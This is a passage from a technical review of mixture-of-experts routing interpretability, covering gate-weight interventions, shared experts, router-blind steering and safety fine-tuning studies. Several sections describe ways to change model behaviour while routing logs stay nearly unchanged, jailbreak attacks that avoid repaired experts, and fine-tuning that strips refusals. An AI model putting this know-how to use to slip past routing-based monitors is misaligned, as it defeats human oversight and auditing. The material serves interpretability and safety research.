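Li (2026), in *Beyond Routing*, changed the gate weights in OLMoE while the same experts ran. For each token in one layer, Li kept the eight selected experts, their outputs and the total M of their gate weights constant. Only the relative weights changed, from g to g′:

$$\sum_{i \in S} g'_i\,E_i(h), \qquad \sum_{i \in S} g'_i = \sum_{i \in S} g_i = M$$

Li first tried making the weights equal, flattening them (a softmax temperature of 2) and sharpening them (a temperature of 0.5). Flattening turns weights of 0.73 and 0.27 into 0.62 and 0.38, and sharpening turns them into 0.88 and 0.12. The table gives the change in prediction error on 96-token passages from Wikipedia, averaged over tests that each changed one of four layers.

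| New weights | Change in prediction error (nats) |
|---|---|
| Equal | −0.014 |
| Flattened | −0.007 |
| Sharpened | +0.024 |

Equal weights made the model slightly better, which is odd because training had adjusted the original weights to lower this same error. The original weights may suit other kinds of text better. In a larger test on the last layer, flattening the weights again had small effects, lowering the error by 0.016 nats on Wikipedia and 0.011 on newspaper text but raising it by 0.004 on general web text.

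### Large weights and useful experts

Li also moved the total M to each of the eight experts in turn and measured the prediction error. The expert with the largest original weight gave the lowest error in 22 of 128 samples (17.2%), compared with the 16 (12.5%) expected from random guessing. This difference could easily be due to chance. The rank correlation between an expert's weight and its usefulness was 0.030, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order.

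An expert's usefulness was partly predictable from the gradient of the error with respect to the layer's output, which shows how to change that output to reduce the error. Using this gradient to choose an expert picked the best one in 50.4% of samples. A router couldn't do this, because computing the gradient requires the text that comes next.

The result was similar in the last layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which selects six experts in addition to two shared ones. The top-weighted expert was the best of the six in 12.5% of the Wikipedia samples and 16.7% of the web samples, compared with 16.7% for choosing one of the six at random. These figures are rough because there were only 24 samples of each kind.

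Putting all the weight on one expert is an extreme change, and the expert that does best alone isn't necessarily the one that contributes most to a mixture. This change can also make the layer's output vector longer. If two experts' outputs are perpendicular and each has length 1, their equal mixture has length 0.71, but either one at full weight has length 1.

Removing an expert is a more natural test, and it gives a similar result. Engmann and colleagues found that gate weight predicted the damage from removal in only one of the 15 layers they tested, and only weakly there. An auditor who ranks a token's experts by gate weight therefore shouldn't assume that the first one mattered most.

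A gate weight can carry information even when it is a poor measure of an expert's importance. If an expert's weight is 0.73 on English text and 0.55 on French text, later layers might use the difference to tell the languages apart, even if another expert contributes more to the answer.

### Equal weights in every layer

If a model works just as well with equal weights, the original weights can't have carried much information that it needed. Li's result suggests this for single layers of OLMoE, but a broader test in *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Chen and Yao, 2026) had a very different result. The test kept the router's rule for choosing experts but gave the chosen experts equal weights, apparently in every layer. Chen and Yao also tried changing which experts were chosen. The table shows the increase in perplexity, which is e raised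 to the average prediction error in nats.

| Routing, with eight experts running | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Wikipedia | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, code | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual choices, equal weights | 49.7% | 20.3% | 34.4% |
| Experts drawn using the router's probabilities | 310% | 135% | 218% |
| Experts drawn uniformly at random | 1,667% | 623% | 2,436% |

Choosing the wrong experts does far more damage than weighting the right ones equally. This fits the finding of Athmaram and colleagues that an expert's identity determines the direction of its effect and its weight determines the size. But the 49.7% rise in perplexity from equal weighting is still serious, since it corresponds to 0.40 nats, or a fall of about a third in the probability of the right token.

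The number of layers may explain much of the conflict with Li's result. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 40 layers, so if the damage added up across layers, each would account for about 0.01 nats. Li tested single layers and found changes of about that size, in both directions. The models also differ, and nobody has run both tests on the same model.

Chen and Yao's test doesn't isolate the weights completely, because new weights in one layer can also change which experts later layers select. Keeping the original experts in every layer would remove this effect.

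A large loss under equal weights doesn't show that the original weights carried hidden information. Suppose expert 1 always has a weight of 0.73 when it runs with expert 2. Anyone who knows that these two experts ran also knows the weights, so the weights add no information. Making them equal would still change the layer's output and could cause a large loss. The test is therefore informative mainly when the loss is small.

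### Weights trained to do better

Separating the two possibilities requires comparing weights that depend on the token with weights that depend only on the expert. Li made this comparison, but with newly trained weights. A small network of about 301,000 parameters received the token's vector, the selected experts' outputs, their identities and their original weights. It gave each expert a score sᵢ, which changed the expert's weight to

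$$g'_i = M\,\frac{g_i\,e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} g_j\,e^{s_j}}$$

The scores started at zero, which leaves the original weights unchanged. Li then trained only this network on a mix of Wikipedia and web text to lower the prediction error. The table shows how much the prediction error changed when the network set the weights in OLMoE's last layer, averaged over three training runs.

| Weights in the last layer | Wikipedia | Web text | Newspaper text |
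|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, specific to each token | −0.194 | −0.005 | −0.061 |
| Trained, one fixed adjustment per expert | −0.043 | +0.001 | −0.007 |
| Trained for one token, used on another | +0.004 | +0.018 | −0.001 |

The last row is the *token-shuffle* control, in which each token gets weights the network computed for another position in the same passage. The gains disappeared, so they must have depended on matching the weights to the token. The fixed adjustments also had much less effect than the token-specific ones.

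Much of the large gain on Wikipedia probably comes from adapting to that kind of text. A network trained only on Wikipedia raised the error on web text by 0.017 nats. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, mixed training lowered the error by 0.017 nats on Wikipedia and 0.008 on newspaper text but didn't help on web text, and Li did only one training run.

These results show that gate weights can carry useful information about individual tokens after training, but not that the original weights did. The new network had access to the experts' outputs, which don't exist when the router computes its scores. When Li withheld those outputs from networks trained on Wikipedia, the gain on new Wikipedia text fell from 0.152 to 0.012 nats. Most of the improvement therefore depended on information unavailable to the router.

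### The total weight

Li held the total weight constant, and other experiments show why this was necessary. Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation*, disabled half of the experts in every layer of five models. If a token was routed to a disabled expert, no other expert replaced it. The token's remaining experts either kept their weights or had them rescaled to add up to one. The table gives the perplexity on Wikipedia text.

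| Model | Weights add up to one in training | Intact model | Weights kept | Weights rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | no | 9.00 | 17.21 | 258,622 |
| OLMoE | no | 10.89 | 799 | 16,073 |
| Granite-3.1-3B | yes | 7.89 | 113 | 74 |
| Granite-3.1-1B | yes | 9.22 | 256 | 187 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | yes | 8.01 | 11.23 | 11.54 |

In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, rescaling alone made a usable model useless. If a token's remaining weights added up to 0.15, for example, rescaling would multiply each remaining expert's contribution by 6.7. Rescaling did much less damage to the models whose weights always add up to one in training.

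The later layers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite and OLMoE clearly depend on the strength of the experts' combined output, but they may not use the variation in strength between tokens, which could carry information. Rescaling removes that variation, but it also raises the average strength far above its usual level. Giving every token the average total weight would separate the two effects, but none of the methods that Cheng and colleagues compared does this.

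Strength also affects estimates of how much the low-weighted experts matter. Chen and Yao ran only the four highest-weighted experts in each layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B instead of all eight. When they rescaled the four weights to add up to one, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, fell by 4.65 percentage points. When they weakened the four experts by dividing their weights by the total probability of the top 16, accuracy fell by only 0.35 points, which is within the noise. The four lowest-weighted experts seem dispensable on this test. But Chen and Yao didn't try dropping the four highest-weighted ones, so the result doesn't show that the weights identify which experts a model can do without.

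### Rounding, shuffling and hard gates

Rounding or shuffling the original weights would test more directly whether their exact values matter. Nobody appears to have published such a test on a trained language model with the experts held fixed.

Studies of ordinary quantisation, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision, don't isolate the effect of the gate weights. *Launch-Bound and Substitutable* (2026) points out that quantisation also changes the router's scores, and that a large enough change sends the token to different experts. A test of the gate weights alone would round them after the router has chosen the experts, as in the two-expert example in the theory section, and keep the original choices in later layers.

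Comparisons between soft and hard gates have a similar problem. In *Regime-Gated Residual Mixture-of-Experts for Cross-Sectional Volatility Forecasting*, Ye and Borde (2026) trained small models to predict how much the prices of 1,027 American stocks would fluctuate over the next five days. A soft gate mixed corrections from four experts, while hard gates selected one. The hard gates consistently gave worse forecasts, even though the experts had the same design and training budget. This is some evidence that mixing is useful, but a hard gate discards three experts' outputs as well as the exact weights. Mixing all four experts with equal weights would be a better comparison.

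### A direct test for leakage

A direct test would estimate I(B; g | S), the leakage measure adapted earlier from concept bottlenecks, where B is a behaviour such as whether the model refuses a request, g is the gate weights and S is the expert choices. Researchers would record the choices and weights just before the model starts its answer, for many requests it refuses and many it doesn't. They would then train one classifier to predict refusal from the choices alone and another to predict it from both the choices and the weights, and compare their average log losses on new requests. If the losses were 0.40 and 0.25 bits, the weights would add about 0.15 bits of information about refusal.

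The second classifier has more inputs, which could help or hurt it for reasons unrelated to leakage. A third classifier that receives the choices plus weights predicted from those choices would be a fairer baseline, because the predicted weights can't contain any information beyond the choices.

A positive result would be unsurprising, because the weights depend on the token's vector in finer detail than the choice of experts does. It would show only that the information is present. The second half of the test is to remove the extra information and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Researchers would force the model to use its original experts in every layer, but replace the gate weights with the ones predicted from the choice of experts. Unlike making the weights all equal, this keeps them near their normal values and preserves whatever they have in common across tokens with the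 same experts. In models where the total weight varies, researchers would also need to replace it with its predicted value.

If the model then refused different requests, it might have been using the extra information, or the new weights might just have disrupted its processing. Testing random weight changes of the same size would help distinguish these explanations. A more specific check is to find a refused and an accepted request for which the model chose the same experts, and swap their gate weights. If the decision depends on these weights, each answer should become more like the other. If nothing changed, the leaked information could still help a gate-based monitor predict refusals, but the model wouldn't need it to decide.

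Nobody appears to have published this test for refusal or any other behaviour. The closest work to its first half is Wang, Fayyaz and Peng's study of reasoning types, described in the section on decoding. Their probes did almost as well when given only how often each expert was selected in four layers as when given the router's scores. This suggests that the exact scores add little information about the type of reasoning, although the two probes may not have used the same layers. Nuriyev and Kulp decoded text from the choices of experts alone, and adding the gate weights to their decoder's input would be easy.

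## Interventions on the paths around the gate

The experiments in the last two sections changed the router's output. Researchers can also leave the router alone and intervene on the paths that bypass it. In an MoE model, these paths are the shared experts, the routed experts that run for almost any input, and the residual stream.

### Shared experts

A shared expert holds common knowledge that routed experts would otherwise each have to learn, and it can also make a layer more accurate. *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (2025) describes a small experiment in which MoE layers learned to imitate one layer of Pythia-70m, a small ordinary language model. Each version used 256 neurons. The imitation left 2.97% of the variance unexplained when all the neurons were in routed experts, and 2.28% when half were in a shared expert.

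In *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how much a trained model depends on its shared experts. They trained two matched models with 498 million parameters. One used two shared experts and 6 of 64 routed experts for each token, and the other used 8 of 66 routed experts. They then set the output of one expert at a time to zero. Removing a shared expert raised perplexity far more than removing a routed one, both early in training and at the end.

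This comparison exaggerates the difference. A shared expert runs for every token, while a routed expert here runs for an average of 6 in every 64 tokens. Even if both mattered equally whenever they ran, removing the shared one would do about eleven times as much damage on average. The shared experts' outputs are also added at full weight, while the six routed experts' outputs are multiplied by gate weights that add up to less than one.

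Random routing is a better test. Li and colleagues replaced the router in one layer at a time with uniformly random choices. In the early and middle layers, this raised perplexity much less in the model with shared experts than in the model without them. They also sampled 256 sets of experts for each token from the router's own probabilities. Across these samples, the variance of the layer's output, relative to the output's size, was about a tenth as large in the model with shared experts as in the other model.

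Suppose one set of routed experts outputs (1, 0) and another outputs (0, 1), which are at right angles. If a shared expert adds (3, 3) to both, the results are (4, 3) and (3, 4), which are only 16 degrees apart. The two vectors still differ by the same amount, but later layers usually normalise the vector before processing it, so the same difference has less effect when the vector is longer.

Li and colleagues also trained models of four sizes, up to 2.4 billion parameters, with 6, 8 or 10 experts running. Going from 6 to 10 experts lowered perplexity by 0.87 to 2.23 in the models without shared experts. In the models with shared experts, it lowered perplexity by at most 0.58, and at two of the four sizes perplexity rose slightly. At those two sizes, the extra expert choices would have lengthened the routing log without improving the model's predictions.

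Athmaram and colleagues suspect that forcing a religion path hardly affected DeepSeek-V2-Lite because the model has shared experts and many small routed ones.

### Routed experts that behave like shared ones

A network can also develop a shared expert that nobody designed. In *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025), expert layers trained to replace ordinary ones sent every token through the same expert by default. A modified training method called "random-K" removed this shared expert with little loss of accuracy.

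In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for such experts in three trained language models. They grouped the 57 subjects of the MMLU test into nine domains, such as physics or business and law, and averaged each expert's gate weight within each domain. An expert became a candidate if it ranked among the top k in more than 80% of the domains (at least eight of the nine), where k is the number of experts the model runs.

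From the candidates, they selected what they call a *standing committee*. They left out a candidate only if another had both a better average rank and a steadier rank across domains. For example, suppose expert A has an average rank of 2 with a variance of 1, B has 3 with a variance of 0.5, and C has 4 with a variance of 2. A and B join the committee, but C doesn't, because A has a better average rank and a lower variance.

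| Model | Experts selected | Committee size | Committee's share of routing weight | Layers where it exceeds half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 1–3 | 14.5–44.0% | 0 of 16 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 1–5 | 14.2–67.0% | 5 of 48 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64, plus 2 shared | 1–4 | 20.4–70.5% | 10 of 26 |

According to the paper's abstract, the committees consistently take the majority of the routing weight, but they did so in only 15 of these 90 layers. The 70.5% comes from four experts in layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite. That committee is still striking because the model already has shared experts for common knowledge.

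The top experts were very stable across subjects. In OLMoE, the sets of eight for two domains had an average overlap of 0.87, so they shared between seven and eight experts on average. But much of this stability may come from how Wang and colleagues measured it, because they generally recorded the routing only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts often end with the same words, such as "Answer:", whatever the subject, and two occurrences of the same token tend to share many experts.

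The same analysis of DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web text in ten languages supports this suspicion. Small committees appeared there too, with 12% to 66% of the weight. But in the 14 layers for which Wang and colleagues give results, only 8 of the 28 members had also been on the same layer's committee for MMLU. That is well above the one or so expected by chance, but the turnover is high for a *standing* committee. Membership also depended on the number of experts running. When OLMoE ran six experts instead of eight, only 39% of the original members remained.

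Wang and colleagues tested the effect of removing the committee, but only in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They suppressed its members in one layer at a time, rescaled the other experts' weights and had the model answer MMLU questions. The share of correct answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 19%, depending on the layer, and the share of questions without an answer rose from 3% to at least 33%.

These effects are huge, but they are weak evidence that the committee does something special. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove random or equally busy experts for comparison. The damage also had little to do with the committee's size. Removing a single expert in layer 21 left 5% of the answers correct, whereas removing four in layer 3 left 17%. With the committee in layer 26 removed, the model still answered 62% of the questions but got only about 5% of those right, compared with the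 25% expected from random guessing among four options. Something probably went wrong with the form of the answers or the scoring, beyond any loss of knowledge. Rescaling may have contributed, since Cheng and colleagues found that rescaling in every layer ruins this model.

If a committee does take most of the weight, the router's remaining choices matter less, even if they are easy to interpret. Suppose the four members in layer 19 ran for every token. The router would then choose only two of the other 60 experts, which allows 1,770 sets (10.8 bits) instead of 75 million (26.2 bits). Those two might have clear labels, such as "chemistry" and "law", but they would share only 29.5% of the weight, or about 15% each. Replacing one of them would change the layer's output by the difference between the old and new experts' outputs, multiplied by about 15% of the total weight. The committee and the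 two shared experts would contribute most of the layer's output, and because they would run for every token, logging them would provide no information about any particular token.

### Steering what the router cannot read

Intervening on the residual stream is a more direct test. Ye and colleagues suggested changing only the router-blind part of a token's vector but left open whether this would change the model's behaviour. *RARE*, the steering method mentioned in the theory section, tests this.

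The experimenters first collect examples of a desired behaviour and its opposite, such as true and false answers to the same questions, and record the vectors that reach the routers. The simplest steering vector is the difference between the two groups' average vectors. The most effective version also accounts for how the vectors vary within each group. The experimenters then add only the router-blind part of the steering vector to the token's vector.

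In the two-expert example from the theory section, the steering vector (2, 0, 0) has the blind part (1, 0, −1). Adding the blind part to the token (2, 1, 3) gives (3, 1, 2), which has the same scores.

To keep the scores stable at later layers too, the method first runs the model without steering and stores the vector h⁰ at selected layers. In the steered run, where the vector is h′, it replaces the vector with

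$$\tilde h = h^0 + P\,(h' - h^0)$$

P removes everything the layer's router can read. The correction combines the visible part from the ordinary run with the blind part from the steered run, so the router's scores match those from the ordinary run. The experimenters applied it in 18 of 27 layers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 37 of 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, so expert choices could still change in the other layers.

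The table gives averages over six models. In the truthfulness test, the models ranked fixed answers to 200 questions by likelihood. In the test of facts, steering had to make a false statement more likely than the true one without changing a similar fact about something else.

| Measure | No steering | Difference of averages | Most effective version |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer ranked first | 41.0% | 46.5% | 58.6% |
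| New fact preferred | 16.8% | 80.4% | 96.3% |
| Similar fact left intact | 85.0% | 13.8% | 22.9% |

The steering clearly changed the models' behaviour, and it also made them more likely to follow harmful instructions. The edits to facts were imprecise, because most of the similar facts changed too. The steering seems to have pushed the models towards the new answer in general, not just for the intended subject.

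At the steered layer, the algebra guarantees that the router's scores do not change. For later layers, the paper reports a check on one model, Mixtral, using the cosine distance between the router's scores with and without steering, where 0 means the scores are in the same proportions. In the last 16 layers, ordinary steering produced distances of 0.038 to 0.119. With the projection and correction, 12 of the 16 distances were below 0.00001, and the largest was 0.004. The experimenters did not count how many expert choices changed, but with distances this small, changes should be rare in most layers.

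Another experiment on Mixtral held the router's choices fixed during steering. When the router could change its choices in response to the steered vectors, four existing steering methods succeeded in 9.5% of cases on average. When the routing was kept from the unsteered run, the success rate rose to 51.8%. Together with the results for projected steering, this is strong evidence that behaviour can change a great deal while routing stays nearly the same. An auditor who relied on the routing log would probably miss the change.

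Steering shows that the blind part can change behaviour in this way, but in ordinary use the behaviour and the routing might still change together. The same paper has some evidence from three unsteered models, which each processed a refusal and a compliant answer to the same request. The eight experts with the most routing weight were listed for each text. The two lists shared an average of 7.9 experts in gpt-oss-20b, 7.8 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 7.2 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, while refusals of different requests shared only 5.3, 5.8 and 6.7 respectively. Overall expert use therefore depended more on the request than on whether the answer was a refusal. But these lists cover whole answers, so the experts chosen for the first few words could still reveal a refusal.

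*RARE* also suggests that shared experts may help steering survive changes in routing, since they receive the steered vector whatever the router does. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the only one of the six models with shared experts, had the highest score for new facts (48.5%) with an older method that doesn't protect the routing. But it also started from the highest score, and its 23-point gain was slightly smaller than the 25-point gain of Phi-mini-MoE, which has no shared experts.

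### When a removal seems to do nothing

Removing a component that the model normally uses may have little effect, because other components can compensate. Athmaram and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for why removing a single expert from a concept's path had no reliable effect. Their test on clock times also left almost no room to detect a specific loss unless the removal was very disruptive, because the model already gave the right kind of token a probability of 99.98%.

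A model can lose most of the running experts in a layer with little effect on its predictions for most tokens. When Engmann and colleagues removed seven of the eight running experts from an OLMoE layer, the median increase in prediction error was below 0.02 nats in every layer they tested, including the last, where the average increase was 0.431 nats. A minority of tokens accounted for most of that average. For the worst-affected 5% of tokens in the last layer, the error rose by at least 2.63 nats, so the correct token lost at least 93% of its probability. In the other layers tested, the corresponding threshold was at most 0.71 nats, or a loss of about half of the probability.

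Tests on the specific behaviour in question are therefore more informative than averages over ordinary text. Removing several components together also helps. If L(A) and L(B) are the increases in error from removing A or B alone, and L(A, B) is the increase from removing both, then

$$L(A,B) - L(A) - L(B)$$

measures how far each makes up for the loss of the other. Suppose that removing a shared expert raises the error by 0.01 nats, that removing a routed expert does the same, and that removing both raises it by 0.50. The difference is 0.48 nats, and it would be wrong to conclude from the separate tests that the model uses neither.

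A large difference can arise either because one component takes over when the other is missing or because both did the same work all along. To tell these cases apart, researchers can record the outputs of all the other components in an ordinary run, then remove A while holding those outputs fixed. If the error rises by 0.30 nats this way but by only 0.05 nats when the other components can react, their reactions offset 0.25 nats of the increase.

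Xu and colleagues came close to this design when they replaced experts and fixed only the later expert choices. If later routers had compensated for the replaced experts, fixing those choices should have made the average effect larger, but it became slightly smaller. So any compensation in those models probably came from the attention layers or from experts that ran in both cases, and a log of expert choices would not record it.

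## Training experiments: when routing changes instead of the experts

The interventions so far all started from a finished model. Training experiments can show whether training changes routing even when the objective has nothing to do with it. The clearest case is safety fine-tuning, in which developers further train an existing model to refuse harmful requests.

In *RASA*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned MoE models to resist *jailbreaks*, prompts that disguise a harmful request so that the model answers it. If training can update every parameter, it can lower the loss either by teaching the experts behind the unsafe answers to refuse or by changing the router to shift the request towards experts that already favour refusals. Liang and colleagues call the second an *alignment shortcut*. It leaves the unsafe experts largely unchanged, so a new kind of jailbreak may reach them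 again.

The shortcut can reinforce itself. As *Router Drift Control* (2026) points out, a token gives no direct gradient to an expert that didn't run for it. He, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*, write the average gradient for expert i's parameters as

$$p_i\;\mathbb{E}\left[Z_i \mid i \in S\right]$$

where p_i is the share of tokens for which the expert runs and Z_i is the gradient from one such token. If fine-tuning cuts an unsafe expert's share of jailbreak tokens from 20% to 5%, the expert gets a quarter of the correction, even if each remaining token teaches it as much as before. Z_i is also proportional to the gate weight, so a lower weight slows the correction too.

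Training can change routers more than experts in some layers and less in others. *Audio-DeepThinker* (2026) reports this for reinforcement learning on an audio model with 128 experts per layer. In a late layer, the router's weights moved about three times as far as the experts' weights, but in the first layer the experts' weights moved nearly four times as far as the router's. The paper concludes that the model mainly learned new routing, but these measurements support that only for the late layers. How far weights move also doesn't show how much the model's behaviour depends on the change.

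### Restoring the old routes

To test that dependence, Liang and colleagues recorded the original OLMoE model's routing at every layer while it read jailbreak prompts. They then forced the fine-tuned model to use this routing while it read the same prompts, and let it write its answers freely. If fine-tuning had repaired the experts, the model should still have refused. They ran the same test on a model trained with their own method, RASA. The table gives the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini judged harmless.

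| Type of jailbreak | Original model | Full fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning, old routes | RASA | RASA, old routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered text | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Fictional framing | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Persuasion | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Restoring the old routes removed between 51% and 73% of the safety that full fine-tuning had added. This comes close to measuring the share of refusals due to routing, though only in one direction and only for the prompt. The rest of the gain remained, so full fine-tuning must have partly repaired the experts too, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge.

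There is less evidence from other models. In Mixtral, restoring the routes after full fine-tuning lowered harmlessness by about 0.4, but Liang and colleagues give no matching figure for RASA. They give no restored-routing figures for Qwen3-30B-A3B, although they state that the shortcut appears in all three models.

RASA's small losses are also a weaker control than they seem. Full fine-tuning had moved OLMoE's routing on jailbreaks five to nine times as far from the original as RASA had, measured by KL divergence (how much two probability distributions differ). Forcing the old routes therefore disturbed the RASA model much less. Randomly changing the routing by as much as full fine-tuning did would show how much of the drop comes from disturbance. Disturbance probably doesn't explain all of it, because the model had to give harmful answers, not just worse ones.

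A more serious problem is that full fine-tuning badly damaged these models. In Liang and colleagues' ablation results, the OLMoE model fine-tuned against fictional framing refused every harmless question in a test of sensitive-sounding requests. It solved about 1% of a set of maths word problems, down from 62% before fine-tuning. No developer would release such a model, and safety training that also includes ordinary questions and answers might rely on routing either more or less heavily.

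The choice of judge is a smaller concern. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rescored the answers of one RASA model and rated 0.93 to 0.96 of them harmless, compared with 0.98 to 1.00 for GPT-4o-mini. Sonnet didn't rescore the restored-routing test, but a disagreement of about 0.05 could explain only RASA's drops of 0.04 to 0.06, not the drops of 0.38 to 0.46.

### Repairing the experts before the router

RASA tries to prevent the shortcut by training the experts and the router in turn. It starts from pairs of prompts that make the same harmful request, a plain version that the model refuses and a disguised version that it answers. For each expert, it computes

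$$\Delta_i = P(i \in S \mid \text{disguised}) - P(i \in S \mid \text{plain})$$

and flags the 10% to 15% of experts in each layer with the highest values. It then freezes the router and trains only the flagged experts to refuse the disguised requests. In the second stage, it freezes the experts and trains the router until its average probabilities on the disguised prompts resemble those on the plain ones. This stage deliberately steers jailbreaks away from the flagged experts, but only after those experts have learned to refuse.

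The flags may partly reflect unusual wording, because disguised prompts contain different tokens from plain ones. In OLMoE, 86% to 96% of the experts flagged during training were in the first four of the 16 layers, where token identity tends to affect routing most.

Full fine-tuning reduced the use of the flagged experts on jailbreaks by only 15% to 18%. Routing therefore changed less than in the usual account of the shortcut, where harmful requests go to entirely different experts. An auditor who searched the routing log for experts that no longer received jailbreaks would probably find none.

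To test whether the repair was necessary, Liang and colleagues restored the flagged experts in a RASA model to their original parameters. Harmlessness fell from 1.00 to 0.31. Restoring an equal number of random experts lowered it only to 0.92, but that comparison means little because RASA had never retrained most of those experts. The drop to 0.31 is more informative because the retrained router was still in place and couldn't keep the model safe with the old experts. To test whether the repair was sufficient, they copied the repaired experts into the original model, which raised harmlessness from 0.10 to 0.74.

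Training only the router lowered harmlessness from 0.47 in the original model to 0.18 for altered text, and from 0.10 to 0.08 for fictional framing. If the original experts could produce refusals once they received the right requests, matching the routing of refused requests should have raised these scores. The training required only the average routing to match, so individual prompts may still have gone to other experts. Still, together with the restored-routing test, this result suggests that refusals after full fine-tuning depended on the combination of new routes and changed experts.

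The choice of experts to train mattered less than expected. When Liang and colleagues trained random experts instead of flagged ones, the models still refused the kind of jailbreak used in training, though their refusal rate on harmless requests was 22 to 72 percentage points higher. Liang and colleagues count this as further evidence for the shortcut because they assume that training random experts works by disturbing the routing. A simpler explanation is that many different sets of experts can learn to refuse. Restoring the old routes in these models would help decide between the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report that test.

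Their best evidence that unsafe behaviour can still be triggered after full fine-tuning comes from a stronger attack, which used OLMoE's weights to search for prompts that would get a harmful answer while avoiding the experts that RASA repairs. The attack succeeded 60% of the time after full fine-tuning and 12% of the time after RASA.

None of this amounts to concealment, because training involved no monitor and the loss didn't depend on how the routing looked to anyone. An auditor can see the change by comparing logs from before and after fine-tuning, but can't tell from the logs whether the flagged experts would still give unsafe answers if a prompt reached them.

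### Fine-tuning that removes refusals

Routing also changes when fine-tuning makes a model less safe. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, fine-tuned OLMoE on 5,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 500 harmful examples. The share of unsafe answers to harmful requests rose from 0% to 62%. During training, the routing of these requests moved further and further from the original model's routing. It changed even when the training data contained only ordinary instructions.

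Kim and colleagues then added a penalty on this movement, measured as the KL divergence between the original and current routing probabilities at the last token of 100 harmful requests. With the penalty, OLMoE gave unsafe answers only 5% of the time. In a harsher test that used only harmful examples, the penalty reduced gpt-oss-20b's unsafe answers from 84% to 7%. The penalty worked in all eight models they tried, so this evidence is much broader than Liang and colleagues'.

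It is less specific, however. Kim and colleagues report a strong correlation between the change in routing and the loss of safety, but both grow during training, so they would correlate even if neither caused the other. The penalty is an intervention, but it doesn't act on routing alone. The easiest way to preserve the router's scores may be to preserve the part of the token's vector that the router reads, and that could preserve refusals whichever experts run. Restoring the original routes in the unprotected models would help separate the effect of routing from the effect of changes to the vector.

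### Load balancing and what all tokens share

Load balancing affects routing throughout pretraining, long before anyone fine-tunes for safety. Wang and colleagues, in their work on expert specialisation, prove that it discourages the router from using whatever all tokens have in common. They write each token's vector as a shared part μ plus an individual part ξ_i, where the individual parts average to zero:

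$$h_i = \mu + \xi_i$$

For small scores, a softmax is nearly linear. Averaged over N tokens, the weights of the n experts are then roughly

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{softmax}(Wh_i) \approx \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1} + \frac{1}{n}\left(W\mu - \overline{W\mu}\,\mathbf{1}\right)$$

where the bar denotes the average over experts and **1** is a vector of ones. The individual parts have cancelled out. Perfect balance requires every expert to have an average weight of 1/n, so the term in brackets must be zero, which means that μ must add the same amount to every expert's score.

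Suppose a layer has two experts, and the shared part μ adds 0.4 to the first expert's score and nothing to the second's. The average weights are then about 0.6 and 0.4. If the router changes so that μ adds 0.2 to both scores, the average weights become equal and μ no longer affects the routing.

This creates a blind spot for someone reading the router, and counting directions wouldn't reveal it. Two tokens that differ only in how much of μ they contain get the same routing, even though later layers may treat them differently. The result doesn't imply that routing omits *rare* properties, such as a harmful request in ordinary text, because those belong mostly to the individual part.

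The proof uses a simplified balancing loss and assumes the router has no other objective. Wang and colleagues therefore expect real routers to only partly suppress the shared direction. In gpt-oss-20b, which they describe as trained with a balancing loss, the tokens' vectors become more alike with depth. After layer 11, the router's outputs don't become correspondingly more alike, and the router responds only weakly to the shared direction. Trinity Mini, which was trained without such a loss, shows no sign of this suppression. But its developers also used a different training algorithm, and its vectors don't become more alike with depth, so its router had less to suppress.

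### The match between a router and its experts

A balancing loss may also weaken the connection between an expert's router score and what the expert does. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, derive this connection from the gradients. When expert i processes a token with vector h, the prediction loss L has these gradients for the router's row w_i and for any row u of the expert's input weights:

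$$\nabla_{w_i} L = \gamma\,h, \qquad \nabla_{u} L = \delta\,h$$

Only the numbers γ and δ differ, so under plain gradient descent both rows accumulate multiples of the same vectors, those of the tokens that the expert received. If the two rows match well, a high score means both that a token goes to the expert and that it resembles the tokens that shaped the expert.

A balancing loss interferes because it adds a multiple of h to every expert's router row, including the rows of experts that didn't run. Ahrac and colleagues trained two 1-billion-parameter models from the same starting weights on about 50 billion tokens. One used a balancing loss, and the other balanced its experts by adjusting a constant for each one. The table shows the average cosine similarity between different experts' router rows.

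| MoE layer (of 0–8) | With balancing loss | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.13 |

The balancing loss may not be the only cause of this large difference, because the first model also had a *z-loss*, a penalty on large router scores. The balancing loss depends on the scores only through a softmax, so for each token its gradients for all the router rows add up to zero. Under plain gradient descent, it can therefore shrink the differences between rows but can't add a component common to all of them. The z-loss can add one because it pushes every row in the same direction. Training a third model with only one of the two penalties would separate their effects.

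High similarity between a router's rows also doesn't necessarily make the router less informative, because a component that all the rows share has no effect on routing. Subtracting the average row before comparing the rows would give a better measure.

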